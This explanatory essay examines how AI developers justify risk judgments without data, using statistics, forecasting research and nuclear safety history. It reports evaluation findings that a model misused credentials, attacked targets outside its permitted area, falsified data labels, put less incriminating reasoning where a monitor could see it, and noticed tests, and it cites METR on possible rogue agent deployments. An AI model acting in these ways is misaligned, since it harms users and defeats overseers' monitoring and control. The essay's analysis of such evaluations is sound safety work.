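# Justifying AI risk judgments that cannot be derived from quantitative data

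## What does it mean to judge a risk without data?

A risk judgment is a conclusion about how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Insurers and engineers usually base these judgments on records, such as the number of house fires a year or engine failures per million flights. The companies that build the most capable AI models have no such records for the harms that worry them most, because those harms have never happened. They still have to decide whether to release a model, and regulators, outside reviewers and sometimes judges have to decide whether to accept their reasons. Nuclear engineers, space agencies and aircraft makers faced the same problem decades earlier, and most of the methods now used to judge AI risks come from them.

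OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in late summer 2026. Its new model, GPT-6 Astra, could find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without a person guiding each step. This put Astra at the "Critical" level of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rules for dangerous capabilities. That level covers capabilities that could open a new route to severe harm "with no ready precedent". OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had concluded the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but it gave no probability. It released the model two days later.

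It is not obvious what a probability of disaster would have meant for Astra, because there was no earlier batch of similar models whose disasters someone could count. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties, describes the finding that a model has or has not crossed a danger threshold as partly "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

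### Two meanings of probability

On one interpretation, a probability is a frequency. The claim that a pump fails once in a thousand starts describes how pumps behave, and anyone with enough pumps and time can check it by counting failures. A frequency requires many trials that are alike in the respects that matter.

The other view is that a probability is a degree of belief, or how confident someone is given what they know. This view makes sense of probabilities for events that happen once or never. A geologist who gives a particular volcano a 10% chance of erupting this decade is reporting such a belief. Other people can't repeat the decade to test it, but they can ask whether it fits the evidence and whether the geologist's past 10% forecasts came true about a tenth of the time.

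The chance that Astra contributes to a catastrophe is a probability of the second kind. Frequencies can inform it, but someone has to decide how much weight to give them. A formula from the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how the result depends on a starting assumption. If an observer begins by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, then watches *n* trials without a failure, the observer should give the next trial a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of failing. After 10,000 clean trials that is about one in 10,000, which sounds reasonable. After no trials it is one half, and hardly anyone believes that a new model has an even chance of causing a catastrophe on its first day. The one half comes entirely from the starting assumption, and when data are scarce, so does a good part of any such estimate.

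### Words, scores and numbers

A developer can express a risk judgment in three forms. A quantitative assessment attaches a probability, or a range of probabilities, to a measured amount of harm. A semi-quantitative assessment uses scores, for example multiplying a likelihood of 2 out of 5 by a severity of 5 out of 5 to get 10. These scores rank risks, but a risk that scores 10 does not necessarily carry twice the expected harm of one that scores 5. A qualitative assessment describes the risk in words.

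European regulators accept risk judgments expressed in words, as a matrix, or as numerical ranges. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives an example of each: a rating such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix that pairs an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact, and a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" is a judgment in words, and so is a risk rating from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic raised that rating from "very low" to "low" in 2026 after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

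### What a clean test record can show

If no failure record exists, a developer might try to make one by running the model many thousands of times before release and counting the failures. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that a single failure proves that failure is possible but doesn't show whether the rate is tolerable. Finding no failures tells the developer even less, and a short calculation called the rule of three shows how little.

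Suppose every trial has the same unknown probability *p* of failing, and no trial affects another. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Now look for the failure rate at which a clean run that long would come up only one time in twenty:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean record of that length would have less than about a 5% chance of occurring.

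A system that passes ten thousand tests without a failure could therefore still have a failure rate of 0.03%. To support a claim of one in a million, a developer needs about three million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one test fails. Aircraft designers aim to keep catastrophic failures below one in a billion flight-hours. By the same rule, demonstrating this would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) says that the aerospace figure is a target for the safety argument and that nobody treats it as a measurement. It also doubts that AI developers can calculate against any comparable number, since they lack base rates, a system that stays the same, and a workable list of the ways it can fail.

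The tests behind Astra were large by the standards of the field. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model, describes a test that replayed 54,218 tasks from the company's own use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra took over at the last turn with simulated tools, and an AI monitor graded its behavior from 0 to 4 for misalignment, a model's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers or users. The monitor graded 34 runs at severity 3, for acts such as using a secret credential without permission, and none at severity 4, the grade for behavior that forms part of a broader misaligned plan.

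The rule of three gives an upper bound of about one in 18,000 for the rate of severity-4 flags on such tasks. That is reassuring for a single user, but at that rate a service that handled a million similar tasks a day would have about 55 such flags daily.

Those counts are of flags, however, and the monitor may miss real cases. Medical researchers have long known this difficulty. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing evidence of harm from treatments, recommends asking of any trial that reports no side effects how thoroughly the investigators looked, and how many patients they followed and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the sample size. If a monitor catches a fraction *d* of the real cases, the bound on the real rate becomes 3/(*nd*), so a monitor that misses half of them doubles the bound, here to one in 9,000. OpenAI's monitor relied on the model's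 chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating material there. For severity 4, *d* is unknown, because OpenAI had seen that grade triggered only by mistake or in artificial checks of the monitor.

### When the tests differ from the world

The calculation also assumed that the trials resemble what will happen after release, but many safety tests are not designed to do so. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) likens benchmarks built from hard, hand-picked tasks to debugging because they are good at exposing weaknesses but provide little evidence of how often a given user will run into one.

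Astra's results show how much a test's set-up can affect its outcome. OpenAI gave the model some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a tempting target outside the permitted area. Astra never attacked it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a different simulation, in which the model faced difficult hacking challenges and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the institute reworded the task to rule out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500. A developer who had run only the first test, or only the reworded version of the second, would have seen little or no sign of this behaviour. OpenAI revised its document six days after release to stress that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

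Results from a second outside tester, Apollo Research, show how a tight bound can mislead. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In 20,000 further runs, where the instructions explained the harm false labels would do, it falsified none. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.015% on the rate in those runs, less than a tenth of the 0.17% that Apollo had already measured without the explanation. The 20,000 runs are good evidence about Astra's behavior when instructions explain the harm, but most instructions don't explain it.

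Better statistics can fix some of this. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) ask when a developer has tested enough to stop worrying about kinds of failure that have not yet appeared. They build on an old method for estimating how many animal species a survey has missed. Roughly, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species equals the share of sightings that come from species seen exactly once. If 10,000 test sessions turn up 40 kinds of failure that occurred once each, the chance that the next session brings a new kind is about 0.4%. Their algorithm uses this idea to compute an upper bound on that chance. The bound stays valid even if the developer checks it after every test and stops as soon as it looks good, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence bound. But the guarantee requires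 test tasks drawn independently from the mix of tasks the model will meet in use, or a known difference between the two mixes that the developer can correct for. The bound also covers only how probable a new kind of failure is, not how bad it would be, which is a serious omission when the failure could be catastrophic.

Even if a developer gets the mix of tasks right, the bound can fail if the model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) calls the belief that behavior under test predicts behavior in use a "silent assumption" of safety benchmarks. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues asked 12 models to tell test transcripts from real conversations. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where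 guessing would give 0.5. The study did not measure whether models notice tests unprompted and change their behavior in response. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites work that links spontaneous recognition of a test to more refusals and inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which altering a model's internal sense of being tested changed how readily it complied with harmful requests.

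Astra voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. In Apollo's tests, the figure was 41.1% at one reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Test awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK institute noted that Astra may have attacked outside targets because it had worked out that they were fake, in which case the figure of 60 in 499 would overstate the danger. When OpenAI excluded every replayed task in which either model voiced suspicion, Astra still drew about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than its predecessor. This is decent evidence that Astra behaves better than its predecessor on such tasks, but weaker evidence for any absolute rate of misbehavior,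 because a model can recognize a test without writing that down.

Running more trials reduces the statistical uncertainty that the rule of three measures, but it does not correct for differences between the trials and the world. If a model recognizes that it is being tested, even three million tests would precisely measure only its behavior in tests.

### Why people want a number anyway

Managers and regulators still have reasons to ask developers for probabilities. Managers have to weigh costs. If a catastrophe would do $200 billion of damage, a safeguard that removes a one-in-10,000 chance of it is worth $20 million on average, and one that removes a one-in-a-million chance is worth $200,000. Managers couldn't choose between these safeguards if both risks were described only as "low". Regulators want to compare companies with one another and over time, and they want statements they can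 hold someone to.

Critics complain that risk judgments expressed in words commit a company to very little. One response to the 2025 framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the framework's standard for safeguards "super vague" and found it unclear what level of assurance would suffice. Cotra (2026), who works at the independent evaluation group METR, argues more broadly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. However, Ziosi and colleagues observe that while numbers make comparison and addition easier, they can also leave out uncertainty and suggest more precision than is justified.

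Engineers and risk analysts have developed three main ways to reason when the failure record is missing or too thin:

- **Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA)** breaks an accident into a chain of events, estimates the probability of each step and combines them. An analyst may have no record of reactor meltdowns and a long record of stuck valves and failed pumps.
- **Structured expert judgment** puts questions to specialists under a fixed procedure for eliciting, checking and combining their estimates. It supplies numbers where measurements have run out, and the procedure is there to limit overconfidence and the influence of whoever speaks loudest.
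- **A safety case** is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. It may contain probabilities, but its main work is to show how each claim rests on other claims and finally on evidence, so that a reader can see where to object.

None of these methods supplies the missing data, so it would be unfair to require certainty of a judgment reached through them. It would also be unfair to judge it only by the outcome, since a reckless release may happen to do no harm. A more useful standard is whether a critic can inspect the judgment, test it and say what would change it. To inspect it, the critic needs the evidence and the reasoning that leads to the conclusion. Cotra asks for this when she argues that outsiders should be able to read an investigation and form their own views. Testing requires claims definite enough for some observation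 to count against them. OpenAI has accepted the principle of stating what would change a judgment, since its governance framework commits the company to document why it finds a risk acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold.

OpenAI's judgment on Astra partly meets the standard. The company published its counts and unwelcome findings from two outside testers, and the arithmetic above suggests that a critic can make good use of them. The testing was real but hurried, and Apollo's lasted three days. OpenAI provided much less on the remaining point. When it announced that the safeguards were sufficient, it did not say how much risk would have been too much or name a test result that would have stopped the release.

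## Should such a judgment be given a number?

OpenAI could have put a probability on its judgment about Astra. People have long argued about whether such judgments should be given numbers. In March 1951 American intelligence officers warned that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce the warning, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had about 65% in mind, and the official had assumed something much lower. Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant. Their figures ranged from 20% to 80%, a disagreement they had not noticed while working on the sentence together.

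Kent drew up a table that assigned odds to five phrases, so that "probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points. He called colleagues who resisted "poets", but admitted they had one strong argument, that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer defines it.

Experiments with the reports of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, support the poets. The panel publishes a numerical meaning for each of its terms ("virtually certain" means a probability above 99%). Budescu, Por and colleagues, in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested lay readers in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers tended to take high probabilities as lower than the panel meant and low ones as higher. Only 27% read the terms as the panel intended, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news summary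 of the study. When the researchers gave the numbers alongside the terms, the share rose to 40%.

Vague wording also protects the forecaster. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability of 10% or 90%, so almost no outcome can prove the forecast wrong.

The standard vocabularies also don't cover low enough probabilities for catastrophic risks. Kent's lowest phrase, "almost certainly not", covered roughly 2% to 12%, and the lowest category in the current US intelligence guidelines covers 1% to 5%. Much of the argument about AI catastrophe concerns probabilities below 1%.

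METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, though not the means to make them highly robust. A reader can't tell from "plausibly" whether METR thought the chance of this happening was 0.01%, 1% or 30%. Removing a 1% chance of disaster is worth a hundred times as much as removing a 0.01% chance. But a small rogue deployment is not itself a disaster, so anyone who wanted a figure would first have to say which event it described and over what period. Giving a number is useful in good part because it forces people to specify this. In METR's defense, it set out its evidence on means, motive and opportunity separately,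 so a critic can dispute each part, which would be harder if it had given only a figure of 1%.

### How much do coarse categories lose?

People who prefer words to numbers often argue that expert judgment is too rough for exact figures to add anything. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this claim in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using data from a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people made 888,328 percentage forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The researchers then rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its category. With three categories, a forecast of 99% became 83.3%.

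They scored both versions with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event a 60% chance scores 0.16 if it happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Since forecasts on the same question are not independent, the researchers compared average scores on the 380 questions. These are the median increases in error:

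| Scale after blurring | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven phrases in the 2015 US intelligence guidelines | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal categories | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Three categories | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| Two categories | 22.1% | 141.7% |

"Superforecasters" were the top 2% of performers each year. Their percentages look dramatic partly because their errors were so small to begin with.

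These results are strong evidence against a scale of low, medium and high. They are much weaker evidence against seven well-defined phrases, with which the ordinary forecaster would lose almost no accuracy. The results also come from questions that resolved quickly, on average 76 days after the forecast, and nobody in the study forecast in words. The results for small probabilities matter most for AI. When the researchers moved every forecast between 0 and 14% to a single value, the median error fell slightly for forecasters as a whole but rose by 32% for superforecasters. So the best forecasters could make useful distinctions among small probabilities, and there is little sign that the rest could. With only 380 questions, the study was too small to test whether anyone can tell 0.01% from 0.1%.

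### Why a risk matrix can reverse two risks

Many organizations rate risks with a risk matrix, a grid that combines a coarse scale of likelihood with a coarse scale of severity and gives each box a rating. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, works through one of Cox's examples, which uses a matrix from a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both get the top frequency rating, but a one-ounce spill counts as negligible, so the first leak is rated "medium" and the second "high". Yet the first leak loses 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

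A better definition of a spill would fix that case, but no choice of boxes removes the problem. Risks with the same expected harm lie along a curve, because a lower likelihood can offset a higher severity, and the boxes have straight sides. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that explains Cox's proof, shows that the curves must cut across boxes, so some points in a higher-rated box carry less risk than some points in a lower-rated one. The errors get worse when severe harms are rare and mild ones common, and Cox found that a matrix can then do worse than choosing at random.

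It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, used Canadian data to test a matrix on 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood. Rarer infections were strongly associated with greater severity, the pattern Cox had warned about, but the matrix still ordered the real infections correctly across its low and medium ratings. The researchers found reversals only after they added invented cases that followed the trend in the real ones. However, the "low" rating covered risks that differed a thousandfold. They recommend keeping the matrix to inform decisions but not to drive them. They could check the matrix against the frequencies of blood infections. A developer who places "AI-assisted pandemic" in a matrix has no comparable data, so an error in the ranking could go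 unnoticed.

### The argument that extinction probabilities are guesses

All of this assumes there is a number worth stating. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) deny this for one important case, the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They allow that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, but object to governments using them. A government that limits people's freedom because of a probability owes those people an explanation, and Narayanan and Kapoor examine how a forecaster might provide one.

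Most risk estimates rest on a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one. Car insurers, for example, can use data on millions of drivers. For extinction by AI, people have proposed as reference classes the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

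A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate how often larger ones occur. Physics and data from nuclear tests indicate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture. For AI, the unknowns concern technical progress and governance, and no comparable theory links them. Some researchers have estimated how much computation human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these estimates far shakier than those about asteroids, and the comparison with the brain does not address loss of control.

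That leaves personal judgment, and estimates based on it vary widely. In a months-long tournament in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert gave 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to read off the published graph. Participants had incentives to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

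Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions, which might lead people to trust a forecaster, wouldn't reveal a habit of exaggerating tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. Their forecasts differ on only one event in a hundred, and only slightly, so chance variation outweighs the difference in their average scores. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with a logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

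This part of the argument is weaker than it seems. The enormous figures come from averaging over all the events, most of which are irrelevant to the dispute. Suppose someone looks only at events to which a forecaster gave 1%, and finds 300 independent ones, none of which occurred. By the rule of three, this is already evidence that 1% was too high. The real obstacle is the missing reference class, because nobody has 300 events that resemble extinction by AI.

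### What the replies establish

Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that a unique event can have a probability in the Bayesian sense of a degree of belief, but they doubt that anyone has good grounds for such beliefs about extinction by AI. Some replies misread this position. The podcast Doom Debates, for example, accused them of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024). Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report an older answer to skeptics, that every event is unique in some way and that everything depends on how one defines the reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but they consider extinction by AI far more unusual than the wars and elections that forecasters have shown skill at predicting.

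*A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities make people accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor also favor forecasting milestones in AI. The two sides disagree about whether skill at predicting progress carries over to predicting catastrophe, and so far neither side has a way to show that it is right.

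A reader's comment on the essay asks what may be the hardest question for it: if the risk is so uncertain, how can Narayanan and Kapoor be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk? They answer in a note to the essay that people who want to restrict freedom must justify their estimates first. This is a position on the burden of proof, the rule for who must make their case and what happens if nobody can. Someone else might put the burden on developers to show that their product is safe, and no forecast can settle which position is right.

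Another commenter observes that "the probability of doom" leaves out what people do about it. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. The commenter concludes that probabilities are useless here. That conclusion seems too strong for a developer deciding about one model. The developer can ask for estimates of the chance of a given harm with and without a safeguard, and the decision depends on the difference between them.

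Narayanan and Kapoor are also right that numbers don't solve the problem Kent found with words. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15%. Experts were bewildered. She had given an exact figure, but they still didn't understand what she meant by optimism.

The case against giving a number is strong when someone quotes a single figure for extinction as a reason for a law. It is much weaker when someone asks a developer for the chance that an agent will escape its test environment in the next six months, because the company's own logs record similar incidents and everyone can see the answer within six months.

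### Ranges, sets of probabilities and confidence ratings

An analyst who distrusts a single figure can give a range. Budescu (2016) recommended that the IPCC let its authors narrow the standard range for a term when their data allow it, for example by writing "Likely (65%–75%)". This keeps the word for readers who prefer words and gives other readers a more exact range.

When estimates of a rare catastrophe's probability span a wide range, the average can be far above the middle value. If an analyst thinks the chance of disaster is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%, the middle value is 0.1% but the average is about 3.4%, nearly all of it due to the 10%. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% and warns that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Friedman and colleagues hold that, for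 probabilities in general, such uncertainty should be collapsed into one expected value. For a single decision, their argument is stronger. A company that releases the model once faces the average, 3.4%, whichever of the three figures is correct. The spread is still worth reporting because it shows how far one good piece of evidence could move the estimate.

Imprecise probability is a more radical proposal. Its defenders say that thin evidence may not support any single degree of belief, even an average. They represent an analyst's belief about an event as a set of probabilities, and call the lowest and highest values the event's lower and upper probabilities. The analyst does not treat the values in between as equally likely, since averaging them would again give a single probability.

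If a disaster would cost $200 billion and the evidence only narrows its probability to between 0.001% and 1%, a safeguard that would remove the risk entirely is worth between $2 million and $2 billion. If the safeguard costs $1 million, the company should buy it whichever probability in that range is correct. If it costs $3 billion, no probability in the range justifies the expense on these grounds. At $100 million, the decision depends on which probability is correct, so the company needs a further rule, such as preparing for the worst case. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that governments choose policies compatible with a range of risk estimates follows much the same logic.

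Honest analysts who use a set of probabilities may end up with one so wide that it leaves most of the interesting decisions unsettled. Someone who starts with every probability from 0 to 1 can't even learn from evidence in the usual way, because no evidence changes a probability that starts at exactly 0 or 1.

The IPCC handles weak evidence by rating confidence separately from likelihood. Likelihood is how probable a result is. Confidence, rated on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high", reflects the amount, quality and agreement of the evidence. Most people would say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. They might also say 50% about a question they knew nothing about, but with hardly any confidence. A developer using both ratings for Astra could report high confidence that severe flags are rare on replayed coding tasks, and low confidence in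 any figure for the probability of catastrophe. A single rating of "low", like those Anthropic has used, could mean that the company has good evidence of a small risk or that it has found little evidence of a large one.

In practice, people conflate likelihood with confidence. Friedman and colleagues cite the 2017 US intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the presidential election, which included a table of likelihood terms but used none of them in its key judgments, giving levels of confidence instead. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, argues that the IPCC's likelihoods express only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis, according to some method of scoring that compatibility. Dethier rejects reading them as frequencies or degrees of belief because the panel calculates them with both frequentist and Bayesian statistics.

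Every approach so far needs a list of events to rate. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that advanced AI lacks such a list, since nobody has thought of many of the possible harms. It proposes that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate the probability and cost of each. The proposal is modeled on an exercise that US law already requires of insurers. In one version, each insurer must estimate its losses if a car bomb spread radioactive cesium from a named street corner in Atlanta. That exercise doesn't require insurers to estimate how likely the attack is. Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to estimate the probability as well, which Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can justify. The scenarios would be useful even if the underwriters failed at this, because a developer can't test for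 a harm that nobody has thought of.

### Measuring something else instead

Regulators who can't get a credible probability of harm may be tempted to measure something easier, such as a model's capability. One option is perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. A rule could set perplexity thresholds and require developers to show adequate safeguards before a model crosses each one.

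A language model gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Perplexity summarizes the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ that it gave to the words that actually came:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*)

If a language model gives each correct word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can calculate its perplexity on the same text by the same method, without the guesswork involved in estimating a probability of extinction.

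Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, but the worry is about harm. A limit on perplexity would also be easy to game. A developer could adjust a model to spread its probabilities more evenly but still rank the same word first. Its perplexity would rise, but its answers would stay the same if it always chose the top word.

The limit could also push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. That training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. Developers who kept to the limit could therefore build more dangerous models, and the published figures would not show it. Even if the figures were reliable, they would only determine when a developer had to justify its safeguards, and someone would still have to judge whether those safeguards were good enough.

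## How does probabilistic risk assessment handle missing data?

When there is no record of an accident, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) uses records of the smaller failures that could lead to it. Some of those failures have no record either, so the analyst has to use a simplified model or an expert's estimate for them. Nuclear engineers have argued for fifty years about how much to trust the result.

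### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with one mishap and works forward. Suppose a reactor loses its main supply of cooling water about once in ten years. The analyst asks what has to work next, such as whether the reactor shuts down and whether the backup pumps start. Each question splits the tree into a yes branch and a no branch, and each path through the branches is an accident sequence. To find how often a sequence will occur, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the first mishap by the probability of each branch along the path, given the branches before it.

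A fault tree works backward from a failure to its causes, and it supplies the probabilities for the branches. Take the failure "no backup cooling" at a plant with two backup pumps, either of which can do the job alone. Both must fail, so the analyst joins them with an AND gate. Each pump fails if its motor doesn't start or its valve sticks, so those causes go under an OR gate. The analyst continues downward until reaching parts that have a failure record. If the motor fails on 4 demands in 10,000 and the valve on 6, the pump fails on about 10, or one in 1,000, because small probabilities under an OR gate roughly add up. Under an AND gate they multiply, provided the failures are independent:

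0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Both pumps would then fail one in every million times the plant needs them. Since it needs them once in ten years, it would lose all cooling about once in ten million years.

### When one cause disables both pumps

Real pumps are rarely independent. They may share a power supply or stand in the same room, where a fire could disable both. When one cause makes several components fail, engineers call it a common-cause failure. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the example of two pumps that fail because someone maintained both incorrectly.

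A simple way to allow for it is to assume that some share of each pump's failures disables the other pump too. If the share is 5%, the probability of losing both is

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

or about 5 in 100,000, some fifty times the earlier answer. The plant would lose all cooling about once in 200,000 years. Nearly all of this comes from the first term, so the answer rises and falls almost in step with the 5%. Buying a third pump of the same kind hardly helps. If the pumps were independent, it would cut the risk to one in a billion, but a cause that disables all three leaves it close to 5 in 100,000.

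The 5% is hard to check by observation. At that rate both pumps fail together about once in 20,000 demands, so a plant that tested the pair every month would wait more than 1,600 years on average to see one case. Engineers can pool the records of many plants, but then someone has to judge whether the plants are similar enough. Without such records, the 5% is an estimate, and the result depends on it even when the data on single pumps are good. An estimate of 1% would give a probability of 1.1 in 100,000 for both pumps to fail together, and an estimate of 10% would give 10 in 100,000.

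### The Reactor Safety Study

Earlier attempts to calculate the risk of a nuclear disaster had already failed because of common causes. In 1953 a statistician at General Electric, which ran the Hanford weapons reactors, proposed combining the probabilities of every small malfunction in a chain. Within eight months, the company gave up on getting realistic figures. Its engineers couldn't imagine all the paths to failure, and, according to Bartel, the engineers and statisticians didn't know each other's fields. In the mid-1960s a contractor put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. At the lower figure, the average time to an accident at one reactor would be about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, recognized that the contractor could not estimate common-cause accidents reliably, and it did not publish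 the work.

In 1972 the commission tried again. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led a team of more than 50 people who built event and fault trees for two reactors and extended the results to a hundred. The NRC, which had replaced the commission as regulator, published their *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400, in October 1975. No commercial reactor had suffered a core melt, the accident the team cared about most. The largest reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of one melt per 100 reactor-years. That bound was far too high to reassure anyone, so the team had to calculate the probability of a melt instead.

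The NRC announced the results with great confidence. Its press release put a nearby resident's chance of fatal injury in a reactor accident at one in five billion a year. After complaints from Congress, the agency appointed seven reviewers, including past critics and defenders of the study, led by the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound but the study's error bounds "greatly understated". The study's stated margin of error was a factor of 5. The reviewers were sure this was too narrow, but they couldn't say what the factor should be, or whether the study's risk estimate was too high or too low.

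Lewis and colleagues' most striking example was a calculation of the chance that three neighboring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 tries. If the rods were independent, the probability of all three failing would be 10⁻¹². If one in a hundred single-rod failures made the other two rods fail as well, it would be 10⁻⁶. The study's team multiplied these two figures and took the square root, which gave 10⁻⁹. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". An ordinary average of the two is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 500 times higher. The choice of average, which has nothing to do with reactors, therefore changed the result by far more than the factor of 5 the study allowed for all its errors.

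The team made a different mistake when it analyzed the March 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and knocked out safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. The last four relief valves, which kept the pressure low enough to pump water in, stopped working after five and a half hours because they ran out of compressed air. To find out how close the plant had come to disaster, the team treated the valves as if they failed at random, after five and a half hours on average, which implied a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues remarked that, by the same reasoning, a car that went 250 miles on one tank of gas would have a 15% chance of going 500 on the next.

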